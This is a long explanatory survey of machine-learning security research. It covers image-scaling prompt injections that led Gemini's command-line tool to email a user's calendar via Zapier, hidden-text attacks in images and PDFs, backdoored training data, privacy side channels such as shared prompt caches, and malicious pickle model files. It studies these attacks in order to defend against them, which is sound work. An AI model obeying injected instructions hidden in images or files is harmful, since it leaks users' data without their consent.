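An attacker who fools an assistant that can read text and use tools may get it to take an action, whereas fooling a classifier only produces a wrong label. In August 2025, the security company Trail of Bits showed how to do this in *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*. Newer models are less strict about image size, but the software around them often still shrinks large pictures. Trail of Bits made pictures that looked harmless at full size. In the shrunken copy, dark areas turned red, and a prompt injection in black lettering became readable against them.

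The attack worked on Gemini's command-line tool, web interface and API, and on Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark, an assistant from another company. Each system shrinks pictures in its own way, so the researchers first sent test patterns such as checkerboards and concentric circles. They could usually tell from the distortions which resizing method and library a system used. Trail of Bits gives no success rates and describes only one theft in detail.

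In that demonstration, a user had connected the Gemini command-line tool to Zapier, a service that links applications such as calendars and email. When the user uploaded a picture, the model followed instructions in the hidden text to use Zapier, which emailed the user's calendar data to the attacker. The tool never prompted for confirmation.

This theft depended on two separate faults. The first was the resizing, which let the model read text that the user could not see. SecurityWeek pointed out that somebody working at a command line often never sees the shrunken picture. The second was in the default configuration for the Zapier connection, which Trail of Bits had used. It approved every tool call without asking the user.

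The setting allowed a misread picture to lead to stolen data. If the tool had asked for approval, a user who wanted a picture described would have seen a request to email a calendar to a stranger. If Google had fixed only the resizing, the attacker could have hidden the text another way. Vivian (2026), in *AI 黑魔法（10）* ("AI Black Magic"), recalls that in October 2023 Riley Goodside put white text on a white picture, telling the model not to describe the text and to mention a discount at Sephora instead, and the model did so. The resizing fault still mattered, because a careful user who looked at the picture first would not have seen the hidden text.

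According to a summary by AllMind, a market news service, Google acknowledged the research but said the risk arose only when a user had manually disabled safeguards. Trail of Bits said it had used a default configuration. Both statements can be true, because the default came with the Zapier connection and overrode the safeguards built into Google's tool. A user who follows one supplier's standard instructions may switch off another supplier's protection without realising it. Google's response also does not address the resizing, and Trail of Bits mentions no patch for it.

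### Repairs and their costs

Trail of Bits recommends that systems limit the size of uploads instead of shrinking pictures, so that the model receives the same pixels the user sees. The drawback is that the system must either reject an ordinary phone photograph or process it in full. A photograph of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels has about 240 times as many pixels as one of 224 by 224.

If a system has to shrink pictures, Trail of Bits recommends that it show the user the copy the model receives, even in command-line tools. Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size picture, which was worse than displaying nothing because the user appeared to have checked the input. A preview works when one person uploads one picture and looks at it, but it does little for a company that processes thousands of scanned invoices a day or an agent that collects pictures from web pages by itself.

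The company's main recommendation is that text in an image should never trigger a sensitive tool call unless the user confirms it. This protects against every kind of hidden text, including methods nobody has invented yet. But confirmation requests interrupt people, and somebody who approves 50 a day will soon stop reading them. A designer can reduce the number by asking only when data would leave the user's accounts, so the assistant could read the calendar freely but would need permission to email it.

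Trail of Bits advises against relying on finding the least vulnerable way to shrink images. That advice seems too dismissive of averaging, which adds little overhead and defeats the basic attack. But averaging doesn't stop an attacker from hiding white text on a white background, so it can't replace the confirmation.

### Attackers who allow for the preprocessing

Resizing can also hinder an attacker. Engineers have often hoped that shrinking, compressing or blurring a picture would disable an adversarial example. *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems* (Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini, 2022) tested this on attacks that see only a model's final label. It measured each attack by how much it had to change the picture, so a smaller change means a stronger attack.

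A leading attack needed an average change of 3.6 to fool a classifier on its own. When ordinary code first shrank the picture from 1,024 pixels a side to 224 by bilinear interpolation, the same attack needed 25.5, about seven times as much. The attack makes small random changes to the picture and checks whether the label changes. With the simplest shrinking method, 95% of the pixels never reach the model, so most of each change has no effect.

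An attacker who knows about the shrinking can avoid the waste:

1. Shrink the picture to the model's size.
2. Search for an adversarial example at that size, where every pixel counts.
3. Find the full-size picture closest to the original that shrinks to that example.

The last step repeats the image-scaling problem, with an adversarial example as the target picture. Against the simplest shrinking method, the informed attack needed a change of 3.7, almost the same as with no shrinking. Against bilinear interpolation it needed 6.0, so some protection remained. Compression by a neural network gave more protection, since the informed attack still needed 15.8, compared with 25.1 for the naive one.

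The attacker can also find out which preprocessing a system uses. Sitawarin and colleagues' method starts with two nearly identical pictures that the system labels differently. The attacker guesses a shrinking method and alters both pictures in a way that would make no difference if the guess were right. If a label changes, the guess was wrong. On public models, identifying an arbitrary resizing step took 632 queries on average, and about 49 when the attacker tried only common settings. At $1.50 per thousand queries, the price in the earlier studies of query-blocking, this costs between 7 and 95 cents, and the attacker can reuse the answer for every picture.

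Recent tests of preprocessing should therefore be read with caution, because the attacks were not designed to survive it. *MissClick* (2026) describes attacks on models that look at a screen and choose where to click. Compressing or blurring the screenshot cut the success rate against one model from 75% to below 21%, but also cut the model's accuracy on screenshots that had not been attacked from 84% to between 79% and 81%. The paper makes no claim about attacks that take preprocessing into account. *VisualJevBench* (2026) found less benefit, even though its attacks were not designed to survive preprocessing either. Preprocessing stopped 18% to 28% of the attacks that had succeeded without it, and the most effective filter turned 14% of the model's correct answers into wrong ones in one kind of task.

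*Chameleon* (Zeeshan and Satti, 2025) applies the idea of an adaptive attacker to hidden prompts by adjusting each picture according to the model's last response. It reports high success rates against Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the evidence is weak because the tests used 20 images and one model, and the paper gives the success rate as 84.5% in one place and 87% to 91% in another.

### Lettering that survives averaging

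Averaging defeats an attack that depends on a few isolated pixels. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, instead spread the message over the whole picture, using an image generator to build lettering into busy scenes such as foliage or woven cloth. At 512 pixels a side, the texture obscures the words. Shrinking the picture removes the texture and leaves the broad shapes of the letters, and averaging does this as well as any other resizing method. In a separate test of defences, the attack succeeded 68% of the time without averaging and 67% with it.

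The threat is narrower than those figures suggest. Across four commercial models, the attack worked 58.75% of the time when the picture shrank to 64 pixels a side, but 17.68% at 128 and 5.60% at 336. The researchers chose 64 pixels as a stress test and don't assume that products shrink pictures so far. They also had two AI agents use web pages containing the pictures. The agents reported seeing the hidden text in 68% and 30% of cases but took an action the attacker wanted in only about 4%, compared with about 2% for the baseline.

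Zhao and colleagues' defence, ScaleGuard, compares the large picture with nine smaller versions and rejects it if text keeps appearing only in the small ones. It cut the attack's success rate from 61.4% to 24.3%. After one round of retraining against ScaleGuard, the attack succeeded 42.5% of the time without the defence and 15% with it. ScaleGuard wrongly rejected none of 70 ordinary pictures in the first test, though a detector with a 4% false alarm rate would pass all 70 about 6% of the time. ScaleGuard reads every picture ten times, and the researchers did not measure the delay this adds.

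### Checking one copy and using another

All these attacks exploit a difference between the copy someone checks and the copy that takes effect. The antivirus products that saved a clean verdict under a file's location had a similar weakness.

Attackers can also use image resizing to tamper with training data. In *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks*, Quiring and Rieck (2020) hid a small black square in training pictures so that it appeared only when the software shrank them. The model learned to associate the square with a label the attacker chose. Altering 5% of the pictures gave almost perfect control, and the two detectors available at the time missed the alterations. Quiring and colleagues later built detectors that found 99% to 100% of attacks that replaced the whole picture. For small changes like the square, the best method looked for regular spacing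 among the altered pixels and found about 90%. It failed once attackers adapted to it, but a cruder comparison of pixels still worked, so the researchers recommend running both.

Documents can have the same problem without any resizing. Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, gave two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, an algebra quiz as a PDF and asked for worked answers. The page showed five questions and an optional challenge. The file's text also contained a question invisible on the page, and both assistants answered it.

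| Setting | Copy that somebody checks | Copy that takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Vertex AI Studio | Full-size picture, seen by the user | Shrunken picture, read by the model |
| Poisoned training data | Full-size picture, seen by an auditor | Shrunken picture, used in training |
| Howard's quiz | Displayed page, seen by the teacher | Text extracted from the file |
| Automatic moderation, an example from Lohn | Shrunken picture, read by the model | Full-size picture, seen by the public |

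Sound could be vulnerable too, though Trail of Bits named voice assistants only as a subject for future work and reported no attack on them. The arithmetic is similar, because software often reduces the number of samples per second before a model processes a recording. At 16,000 samples a second, a tone of 15,000 hertz, which many adults can barely hear, becomes indistinguishable from an easily audible one of 1,000 hertz. Filtering out high frequencies before reducing the sample rate prevents this, much as averaging does for pictures. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common security flaws, has widened its definition of prompt injection for 2026. According to Vivian, it now covers images, audio, video and inputs that the user may never see.

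To apply complete mediation here, the system should convert the input first and use that same copy for the preview, any security checks and the model. For a photograph, the drawback is little more than a blurrier preview. For a PDF, which is harder, the software could ignore the stored text and give the model a picture of each page, so that the model reads what the teacher sees. That takes more computing and leads to some misread characters, and the software may have to shrink large pages.

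## Filters that reveal what they were meant to protect

Ordinary code around a model decides which records it trains on, which answers it may give and whose requests the system refuses. Engineers often add this code to protect privacy or stop attacks, but it can leak more private information than the model would alone. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) describes attacks on several such components. Most of these components compare one person's data with another's, so an attacker who supplies one side of the comparison can learn about the other.

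### Membership inference and differential privacy

In *membership inference*, an attacker tries to tell whether a record was in a model's training data. If a clinic trained a model only on patients with HIV, membership alone reveals a diagnosis. Models tend to be more confident about examples they trained on, but this is usually a weak clue. On a standard collection of small photographs, a leading attack identified 2.6% of the training records while wrongly naming one in 10,000 of the others. The false alarm rate has to be this low because most records an attacker could ask about were never in the training data.

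*Differential privacy* limits how much one record can change the result. Let *M* be a training procedure that includes some randomness, and let *D* and *D′* be two sets of data that differ in one record. The procedure is differentially private if, for every set of possible results *S*,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Differential privacy limits how much adding or removing your record can change the probability of any result. With ε = 1, no result becomes more than about 2.7 times as likely, apart from the small allowance δ. The usual method caps each record's influence on every training step and adds random noise, which makes the model less accurate.

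The same formula limits membership inference. The share of members an attacker can identify is at most e^ε times the false alarm rate, plus δ. With ε = 1, δ = 0.00001 and a false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, an attacker can identify at most about 0.03% of members.

### Deleting duplicates

Web data contains many copies of the same text and images, and models are much more likely to memorise repeated examples. Developers therefore delete duplicates before training, partly to protect privacy.

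Suppose a clinic collects X-rays and deletes every copy of any image that appears more than once. An attacker has a copy of Anna's X-ray, which shows a fracture, and wants to know whether the clinic has it too. The attacker contributes the copy with the wrong label, "healthy".

- If Anna's record is in the collection, the clinic finds two identical images and deletes both. The model never sees the wrong label and will probably answer "fracture".
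- If Anna's record is missing, the attacker's copy is unique and stays. The model learns to answer "healthy" for that image.

The attacker then queries the finished model with the image. In the first case, the attacker can tell from the model's response that the clinic had Anna's record, even though the model never trained on that record. Debenedetti and colleagues measured how well this attack works under different rules for handling duplicates.

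| What the developer does with duplicates | Copies the attacker adds | Members identified, at one false alarm in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps them all | 8 | 6.3% |
| Deletes every copy | 1 | 98.0% |
| Keeps one of each set of exact copies | 1 | 40.9% |
| Keeps one of each set of near copies | 8 | 90.4% |

The third rule protects better because the developer may happen to keep the attacker's copy and delete Anna's. The first row shows the best earlier attack, which also adds mislabelled copies but can't use the deletions.

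If the attacker adds one copy, Anna's record changes the training data by only one record, so differentially private training would still protect her. The guarantee fails when the attacker adds two slightly altered copies, each close enough to Anna's image to count as its duplicate but not close enough to each other to count as duplicates. Both copies stay if Anna's record is missing, but the clinic deletes all three images if it is present. Her record now changes the training data by two records, so the limit on the factor by which it can change the probability of any result weakens from e^ε to about e^(2ε), or from 2.7 to 7.4 when ε = 1.

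An attacker can make many such copies. The software in these tests treated two images as duplicates if their similarity was at least 0.9. The researchers aimed for copies with a similarity of 0.9 to the target and 0.9², or 0.81, to one another, so that each would count as a duplicate of the target but not of the other copies. They used 256 copies of one photograph to test a system that deleted duplicates and then trained with differential privacy. The developer would have calculated an ε of 1, 1.5 or 3, but the true values were at least 7.5, 17 and 22, respectively. An increase in ε from 1 to 7.5 raises the ceiling on membership inference from 0.03% to 18%.

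The attacker needs a copy of the target record and a way to add data before training. That is difficult at a clinic but easier when a developer collects data from the open web. The researchers still recommend deleting duplicates, because models leak repeated data so readily that keeping the duplicates would be worse.

Some defences against poisoned training data have the same weakness. In federated learning, people train a shared model on their own devices and send in only the resulting changes. A defence called FoolsGold reduces the weight of participants whose changes look too similar, in case one attacker controls them all. An attacker who joins with data resembling a target's can check whether the model learns from it. If it doesn't, the target is probably taking part. This inference was right 85% of the time, compared with 67.5% for a strong attacker who didn't exploit the defence, though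 the test had only five ordinary participants and ten runs.

### Blocking text from the training data

Language models sometimes repeat passages from their training data word for word. Developers can add a filter that compares the output with the training data and blocks any match. If the filter is exact, any passage that gets through was not in the training data.

It is harder to tell when a passage has been blocked, because the model might not have produced it even without the filter. An attacker who can switch the filter off can compare the outputs with and without it. Otherwise, the attacker can write a prompt that makes the passage overwhelmingly likely. If the passage still doesn't appear, the filter almost certainly blocked it.

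Debenedetti and colleagues tried this on GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that lets users block suggestions matching public code. They tested dated additions to a popular open-source project. With the filter on, Copilot could reproduce every addition made after October 2021, but the filter blocked much of the older code. They concluded that the training data was last collected that month, which matched the cutoff for other OpenAI models. The method was imperfect because some older code also got through, but it worked on a commercial product whose filter outsiders could not inspect.

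Private data would make the leak more serious. The researchers built a filter for GPT-Neo, a family of public language models, and added 1,000 secret cryptographic keys to the filter's list of training text. By testing possible continuations one token at a time, they recovered about 90% of the keys, using an average of roughly 340,000 queries. At the earlier examples' price of $1.50 per thousand queries, that would cost about $510. The models had never trained on the keys, so no number of queries would have recovered them without the filter.

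This was a simulation with an exact filter, and the attacker needs some of the text next to the secret to start from. But differentially private training would not have helped, since the filter checks the original text regardless of how the model was trained.

Even the code that shortens long prompts can leak the model's vocabulary. It discards text beyond a fixed number of tokens, so an attacker can add padding and check whether the model still sees an earlier sentence. The result shows how many tokens the padding used and, after enough attempts, which character sequences count as single tokens. This attack recovered GPT-2's whole vocabulary, including several Reddit usernames, but it took about 820 million queries. The practical danger is probably that an attacker could confirm unusual words they already suspect are in the vocabulary.

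### Pooling everybody's queries

Blacklight compares each query with those of all users, so a refusal can reveal what someone else sent. Debenedetti and colleagues submitted 1,000 images as ordinary users, then tested those images and 1,000 others as an attacker. They correctly determined whether each of the 2,000 images had been submitted before.

The attacker must already have the image or something very close to it, but could then find out whether a particular photograph had gone through a medical or moderation service. Keeping a separate history for each account would stop the leak, but attackers could again spread their queries over many accounts. The researchers also suggest, but did not test, refusing only after a random number of similar queries. This would make the leaked signal less reliable but give attackers more attempts to fool the model.

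### Extending the guarantee to the whole pipeline

The mathematics of differential privacy was correct in the test with 256 copies, but the guarantee protected each record in the cleaned set, and Anna cares about the set the clinic collected. A sound guarantee has to cover the cleaning and the training together.

This can require much more noise. If a developer could ensure that one record never changes more than ten others, keeping the overall ε at 1 would mean training with an ε of about 0.1, which takes roughly ten times as much. Another option is to delete duplicates only within each contributor's own data. One person's record would then have no effect on another's, but copies posted by different people would remain.

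An output filter is even harder to cover with a differential privacy guarantee, because a single record decides whether it blocks a passage. The filter would have to make random mistakes. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, a filter that was equally reliable on passages it should block and passages it should allow would be wrong at least 1/(1 + e), or 27%, of the time. A filter that lets through more than a quarter of what it should block is of little use. Developers would do better to remove keys and personal records before they build either the model or the filter, although they will miss some.

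### Timing another customer's prompt

Shared caches in commercial model services leak in a similar way and affect far more people. A language model has to process the whole prompt before it writes its first word. Many prompts begin with the same long text, such as instructions to an assistant, so services store the intermediate results and reuse them when another prompt starts identically. This is called prompt caching. Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompt caching*, lists a price of $4 per million input tokens for Claude Opus 5.5 and $0.20 per million for tokens read from the cache.

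The first word of the reply also arrives sooner when the beginning of the prompt is cached. If all customers share one cache, an attacker can send a guess at the beginning of somebody's prompt and time the response. A fast reply suggests that another customer recently sent the same text. For example, somebody with a leaked draft contract could learn that another customer was having it analysed. Saltzer and Schroeder warned about this kind of sharing in their principle of least common mechanism.

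Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. They timed responses to 250 prompts that should have been in the cache and 250 random ones, and counted a difference in timing only if chance would produce it less than once in 100 million tests. Eight providers cached prompts, and seven of them shared a cache among all customers. One of the seven was OpenAI, which shared the cache for a model that turns text into lists of numbers. The timing also revealed an unpublished part of that model's design.

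The attack could not recover an unknown prompt. The attacker has to guess it one token at a time, and a single mistake ruins every later guess. Each guess also goes into the cache, so a second measurement may only detect the attacker's own first attempt.

The researchers reported their findings to the providers in October 2024, and at least five made changes, such as no longer sharing caches between organisations. Anthropic now states that different organisations never share caches. Google Cloud states on its *prompt caching* page that different projects using Claude models never share them either.

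### The leak returns through resellers

*CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) checked OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in November and December 2025. All three kept different accounts apart when customers connected directly, but the separation failed when customers went through OpenRouter, a relay that offers many companies' models through one account. OpenRouter forwards requests under its own credentials, so the provider treats all OpenRouter users as one customer.

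When one OpenRouter user sent a test prompt that another user had already sent, Groq reported it as cached every time. At Fireworks, the first word took an average of 0.386 seconds to arrive for prompts another user had sent and 0.428 seconds for new ones. At OpenAI, 4.8% of requests showed the leak. Users who gave OpenRouter their own provider credentials were protected again but lost some of OpenRouter's convenience and pricing benefits. Fahey first reported the problem on 14 November 2025. OpenRouter acknowledged it and asked to see the code, but did not respond when invited to view it.

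The problem was still there the following summer. In *KeyPooling*, Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) selected 28 of OpenRouter's most popular models for testing and found that one account could detect another's prompts on 12 of them. One model showed no leak on the route they tried, 11 gave unclear results and four went untested. Five open-source programs for running a relay all had the same flaw when customers shared a credential, and none separated customers by default.

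This team also recovered hidden text on one commercial relay, using the provider's count of cached tokens instead of timing. The target was eight words, each from a known list of four. There are 4⁸ = 65,536 possible sequences, but an attacker who can confirm each word separately needs at most 8 × 4 = 32 guesses. Including all the checks, the experiment took 258 requests. Attempts with longer lists often failed because a cached entry had expired or a request had gone to another server. Sun and colleagues found no reliable way to recover arbitrary text, so confirming a known document is the more realistic threat.

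The provider separated its customers and the relay checked its users' passwords, so neither made an obvious mistake. But the provider's check relied on an identity that the relay had already discarded. Relays can't easily fix this alone. Anthropic, for example, allows an organisation 100 workspaces, so a relay with more customers than that has to put some of them in the same workspace.

### What separate caches cost

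Gu and colleagues expected separate caches to reduce performance only slightly, because different users rarely send long identical openings. AI agents have weakened that argument, since everyone who uses the same agent sends the same opening instructions. Sun and colleagues collected 17 public sets of these instructions and found that all exceeded 1,024 tokens.

In the paper's model of a relay's costs, complete separation made input 2.29 to 3.14 times as expensive. Sharing only the public instructions and separating everything after them raised input costs by 1.7% to 2.5%, which is a good compromise provided the relay never labels private text as public. These figures are based on cached tokens costing a tenth of the normal price. At Anthropic's current price for Opus 5.5, they cost a twentieth, so the penalty for complete separation is probably higher now.

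A service could instead keep one cache and delay the fast replies. Customers would lose the speed, but the provider would still save computing. However, requests queued behind one that uses the cache would still finish early, and an attacker could time those instead. *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) found that when one request used 1,024 cached tokens, all 16 requests queued behind it finished 68 to 69 milliseconds early. Hiding the effect with random delays added an average of 0.15 to 4.9 seconds to each response. The paper also proves that any benefit customers can see from one another's cached text is itself a signal, and it recommends separate caches for groups that don't trust each other.

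Sun and Xiao ran these experiments on their own servers. In *Isonomy* (2026), they tested services from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and found no sign that one request's work affected the timing of the next. On services like these, delaying only the request that used the cache may be enough. Their system delays every request that uses the cache, even within one account, and kept up to 98.4% of the throughput of full sharing, compared with 94.5% with separate caches for each account. It reduced an attacker's advantage from as much as 0.98 to at most 0.07, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is certainty.

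*Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) reports a larger slowdown from separate caches, with the typical wait for a first word rising by about 45% on a model with 14 billion parameters. Its alternative keeps one shared cache and achieved up to 1.6 times the throughput of separate caches. It delays replies only after too many different continuations of the same sensitive text have appeared. This should stop someone guessing a secret one word at a time, but it does nothing about the leaked contract, because confirming a known document takes only one request.

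### Least privilege inside a model

Separate caches limit what customers can learn about one another, but the service still sees everything they send. Some researchers hoped to apply least privilege here too. A phone would turn a photograph into a list of numbers, called a representation, that contained only what the task needed. A service that checks whether somebody is smiling would then learn nothing else about them.

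Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024), in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, proved that this is impossible under common conditions. Let *X* be the photograph, *Y* the correct label for the task, *Z* the representation and *S* any other attribute. The label alone may already reveal something about *S*, and no design can avoid that. In the researchers' collection of face photographs, for example, the label "attractive" was correlated with gender. They therefore asked only that the representation reveal little more than the label does. For every attribute *S*,

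Pr[guess S from Z and Y] / Pr[guess S from Y] ≤ 2^γ,

where both guesses are the best possible and a smaller γ means less leakage. They measured usefulness in the same way, as the improvement in predicting *Y*:

U = log₂( Pr[predict Y from Z] / Pr[guess Y without Z] ).

By the theorem, *U* can't be greater than γ if every label has a nonzero probability for every input. This condition is realistic for subjective labels such as "smiling". Suppose half the people in the photographs are smiling and the representation lets the service judge correctly 90% of the time, which is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times as often as by guessing. Then there must be some attribute that the service can guess correctly about 1.8 times as often as it could from the label alone, for instance 45% of the time instead of 25%.

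The experiments also showed this. For each of the 12 tasks tested on the face photographs, the representation leaked at least one other attribute by more than it helped with the task. For example, a representation trained to recognise smiles made it easier to guess whether somebody was white. When the model was trained to hide the attribute that leaked most, another one leaked instead.

The theorem is less discouraging than it may sound. It doesn't rule out hiding one particular attribute, such as race, and this sometimes worked in the experiments. It also doesn't apply when the input determines the label with certainty, because the phone could then send only the label. Most importantly, "any attribute" includes trivial ones. The theorem covers every useful message, even the single word "smiling". That word reveals how the model judged the photograph, which counts as a leak if the true label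 is uncertain, but few people would object to it. Stadler and colleagues suggest that counting only attributes somebody could feasibly identify might allow a better compromise, though nobody has yet shown how much better.

They also compared their principle with a form of differential privacy in which each phone adds noise to its data before sending it. That method satisfies the principle too, so least-privilege representations can't offer the same protection with a smaller loss of accuracy, although earlier researchers had hoped they would.

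Least privilege still works outside the model. A company can delete the representation after use, or keep it away from staff and programs that don't need it, but customers have to trust the company to do so. Running the whole model on the phone and sending only the answer requires less trust. But the company then has to give every customer a copy of the model, which an attacker can practise on in private, as Skylight did with Cylance's scorer.

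## Model files and model servers that run an attacker's code

Opening a model file can run a program hidden inside it. Training a large model is expensive, so many teams download one instead, usually from Hugging Face, which hosted 2.7 million models in April 2026 (Applegate and Kellas, 2026, *PICKLEFUZZER*). An attacker who publishes a malicious file there doesn't need to fool any model, because the hidden program runs while the file is loading, before the model makes any predictions.

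### Why loading a file can run a program

In a computer's memory, a trained model consists of linked objects, including arrays of parameters, the layers that use them, and settings. Python, the main language of machine learning, has a built-in module called pickle that can save almost any set of linked objects as instructions for rebuilding them. Loading the saved file, known as deserialisation, means carrying out those instructions.

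1. An instruction names a function or a class, such as the one that builds an array, and the loader imports it from the software on the computer.
2. Further instructions supply the values that the function needs, such as the array's shape and its numbers.
3. The loader calls the function and keeps the result.
4. The loader continues until it reaches a stop instruction, then hands the finished object to the program that asked for it.

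*PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that a pickle file can name nearly any Python function, including ones that run operating system commands. An attacker can add a call to one of these and leave the rest of the file unchanged, so the model still loads and works. Specialists have warned about this since 2011. Researchers have found pickle files on Hugging Face that steal passwords or give the attacker remote control of the computer.

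Safetensors, a format that Hugging Face released in September 2022, holds only arrays. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) describes the layout: the length of the header, the header, which lists each array's name and type, and then the numbers. The loader has no instructions to carry out, much as a prepared statement keeps a database from running user input as commands. The file also can't describe the network's structure, which has to come from code the user already has.

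### How much pickle is left

Applegate and Kellas report from the PickleBall study that monthly downloads of repositories containing pickle files rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion over the two years to March 2025. The rise is less alarming than it sounds, partly because the study counted repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month, and their number grew about sevenfold in the same period. In addition, about 1.7 billion of the 2.1 billion downloads came from repositories that offered a safetensors copy, so many of these users may never have opened the pickle file. The other 400 million or so came from repositories that offered their models only in pickle.

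The newest count, in *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026), found pickle files in 9.3% of 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. Kellas and colleagues had found them in 44.9% of popular repositories in March 2025, but their count included repositories of any age. Developers of new models seem to be choosing other formats, but the old files are still online, and one of the new pickle files was downloaded 7.2 million times a month.

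### Scanning files before loading them

The easiest defence to add is a scanner, which reads a file's instructions without running them and flags any that look dangerous. Hugging Face runs several and shows the results beside each model. Many scanners rely on a denylist, a list of functions that a model file should never call.

A denylist has to include every harmful function, which is close to impossible in Python. Every installed package adds functions, and any of them might run a command or load a second file with its own instructions. If 300 functions could do harm and the list includes each one with an independent probability of 99%, the chance that it includes all 300 is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. On average, three will be missing, and an attacker needs only one. Several popular scanners are open source, so the attacker can also test a file in private until it passes.

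Kellas and colleagues tried a widely used scanner, ModelScan, on 252 harmless models and 84 malicious ones. It missed nine of the malicious ones. Five called functions that were not on its list, and three used a permitted function to load the harmful part later. In the ninth, the scanner stopped at an early stop instruction and never reached the harmful part. (Qin and colleagues later concluded that one of the 84 was harmless, so the published rates are slightly off.)

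Even a complete list would fail if the scanner and the loader read the same file differently. Pickle has no official specification, only three implementations that come with Python. Two load files, and scanners often use the third to read a file without loading it. Applegate and Kellas ran randomly generated pickle files through all three and found 14 discrepancies, four of which could let a malicious file past a scanner. Image resizing creates the same kind of mismatch.

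Scanners also often return no verdict. *Beyond F1* (Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues, 2026) tested three scanners at eBay on 135 groups of artificial files, 70 malicious and 65 harmless. ModelScan's verdicts were all correct, but it returned them for only 67 groups, leaving 48 malicious and 20 harmless groups undecided. A company that lets undecided files through would admit 69% of the malicious groups. One that follows fail-safe defaults and refuses them would admit no malicious groups but would turn away 31% of the harmless ones. Another scanner, ModelAudit, returned a verdict for every group and flagged all the malicious ones, but it also flagged 92.3% of the harmless ones.

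Frequent false alarms make warnings less useful. For their survey, Qin and colleagues had Hugging Face's own scan results for 8,859 pickle files. Hugging Face had labeled about a third of them "caution" and 21 "unsafe". The researchers inspected all 21 and found nothing malicious. Most were versions of a popular object-detection program that uses a risky function for an ordinary purpose.

### Asking a language model to judge the file

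DITTO, the scanner that Qin and colleagues built, checks which functions a file names and how it uses them. It finds the pickle instructions with the machine learning library's own loader, so both locate the same instructions. It then simulates them, recording each risky call without making it, and removes routine steps from the record, which shortens it by 89% on average. Finally, a language model checks whether the remaining calls make sense as part of rebuilding a model.

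DITTO caught all 92 malicious models in a test and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the 959 harmless ones. It took 4.2 seconds per file, compared with about 0.2 seconds for the older scanners. Its accuracy is a large improvement, but 92 malicious files can't establish a miss rate of zero. A scanner that misses 3% of malicious files would still catch all 92 about 6% of the time.

The result also depends on which language model judges the files. DITTO uses a DeepSeek model by default. With GPT-4.1-nano, it missed 24 of the 92, mostly demonstration files that ran a harmless command. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it made no mistakes. The scanner is also open to prompt injection, because an attacker can write text into the file for the language model to read. Qin and colleagues tried this in preliminary tests and report one example, which DITTO caught. One example is too little evidence to rely on against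 an attacker who can keep trying.

### Restricting what a file may load

A restricted loader instead lists the functions that a file may use and rejects everything else. This follows the principle of fail-safe defaults, so a gap in the list blocks a harmless model rather than admitting a malicious one.

PyTorch, the most widely used machine learning library, added a restricted loader in 2022 and has since made it the default. In the test by Kellas and colleagues, the loader blocked all 84 malicious models, but also 95 of the 252 harmless ones. In a separate sample of 1,426 repositories that offered models only in pickle format, 15.4% contained a model it couldn't load. The maintainers of flair, a library for analysing text, turned off the restriction so their models would load, which left their users dependent on scanners.

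Kellas and colleagues propose PickleBall, a system that writes a separate list for each library. It analyses the library's source code in two steps before anybody loads a model.

1. It starts from the class of model that the user expects and collects every type of object that such a model can contain, then every type that those objects can contain, until it finds nothing new.
2. It notes which functions the library needs to call to rebuild those objects. This second list is much shorter. For one object-detection library, a file may refer to 1,816 functions and classes but call only 61.

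PickleBall enforces both lists while the model loads. If the file refers to something that isn't on them, PickleBall substitutes an empty stand-in and stops the program only if the stand-in is used. Model files often contain leftovers from training that are never needed again, so this allows many harmless files to load. The analysis took a median of 14 seconds per library, and the checks increased loading time by a median of 1.75%.

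PickleBall applies least privilege to each library separately. It blocked all 84 malicious models and loaded 201 of the 252 harmless ones, compared with 157 for PyTorch's loader. The gain varied by library. PickleBall loaded 17 of flair's 18 models, none of which PyTorch's loader accepted, but only 15 of 51 for the object-detection library. The researchers also had to adjust some libraries by hand before PickleBall could analyse them.

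| Defence | Test | Files it judged | Malicious files missed | Harmless files flagged or blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Kellas and colleagues | 100% | 10.7% | 6.3% |
| ModelScan | Qin and colleagues | 79.3% | 8.4% | 4.9% |
| ModelScan | Lan and colleagues | 49.6% | 0% | 0% |
| PickleScan | Qin and colleagues | 98.3% | 0% | 28.7% |
| ModelAudit | Lan and colleagues | 100% | 0% | 92.3% |
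| DITTO | Qin and colleagues | 100% | 0% | 0.7% |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | Kellas and colleagues | 100% | 0% | 37.7% |
| PickleBall | Kellas and colleagues | 100% | 0% | 20.2% |

The error rates count only the files that each tool managed to judge, and the three collections differ, so small differences between rows mean little. DITTO has the best figures, but a restricted loader has the advantage, not shown in the table, of stopping a forbidden call whether or not anybody recognises it as an attack. An attacker can get past the loader only by building something harmful out of permitted functions or by finding a mistake in the loader itself. Kellas and colleagues knew of no attack built from permitted functions. An example of a loader mistake appeared in April 2025, when a flaw in PyTorch's restricted loader, CVE-2025-32434, let a specially made file run code.

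### Changing the format

Safetensors removes the need for either list, but getting people to switch is difficult. Hugging Face offers a tool that converts a model and sends the owner a request to add the new file. Casey and colleagues found that 83.5% of these requests were still open, although owners had accepted more of them in 2024 than in 2023. Among older repositories that did add a safetensors file, 98.7% also kept the pickle file, so anyone whose software loaded the old file was no safer.

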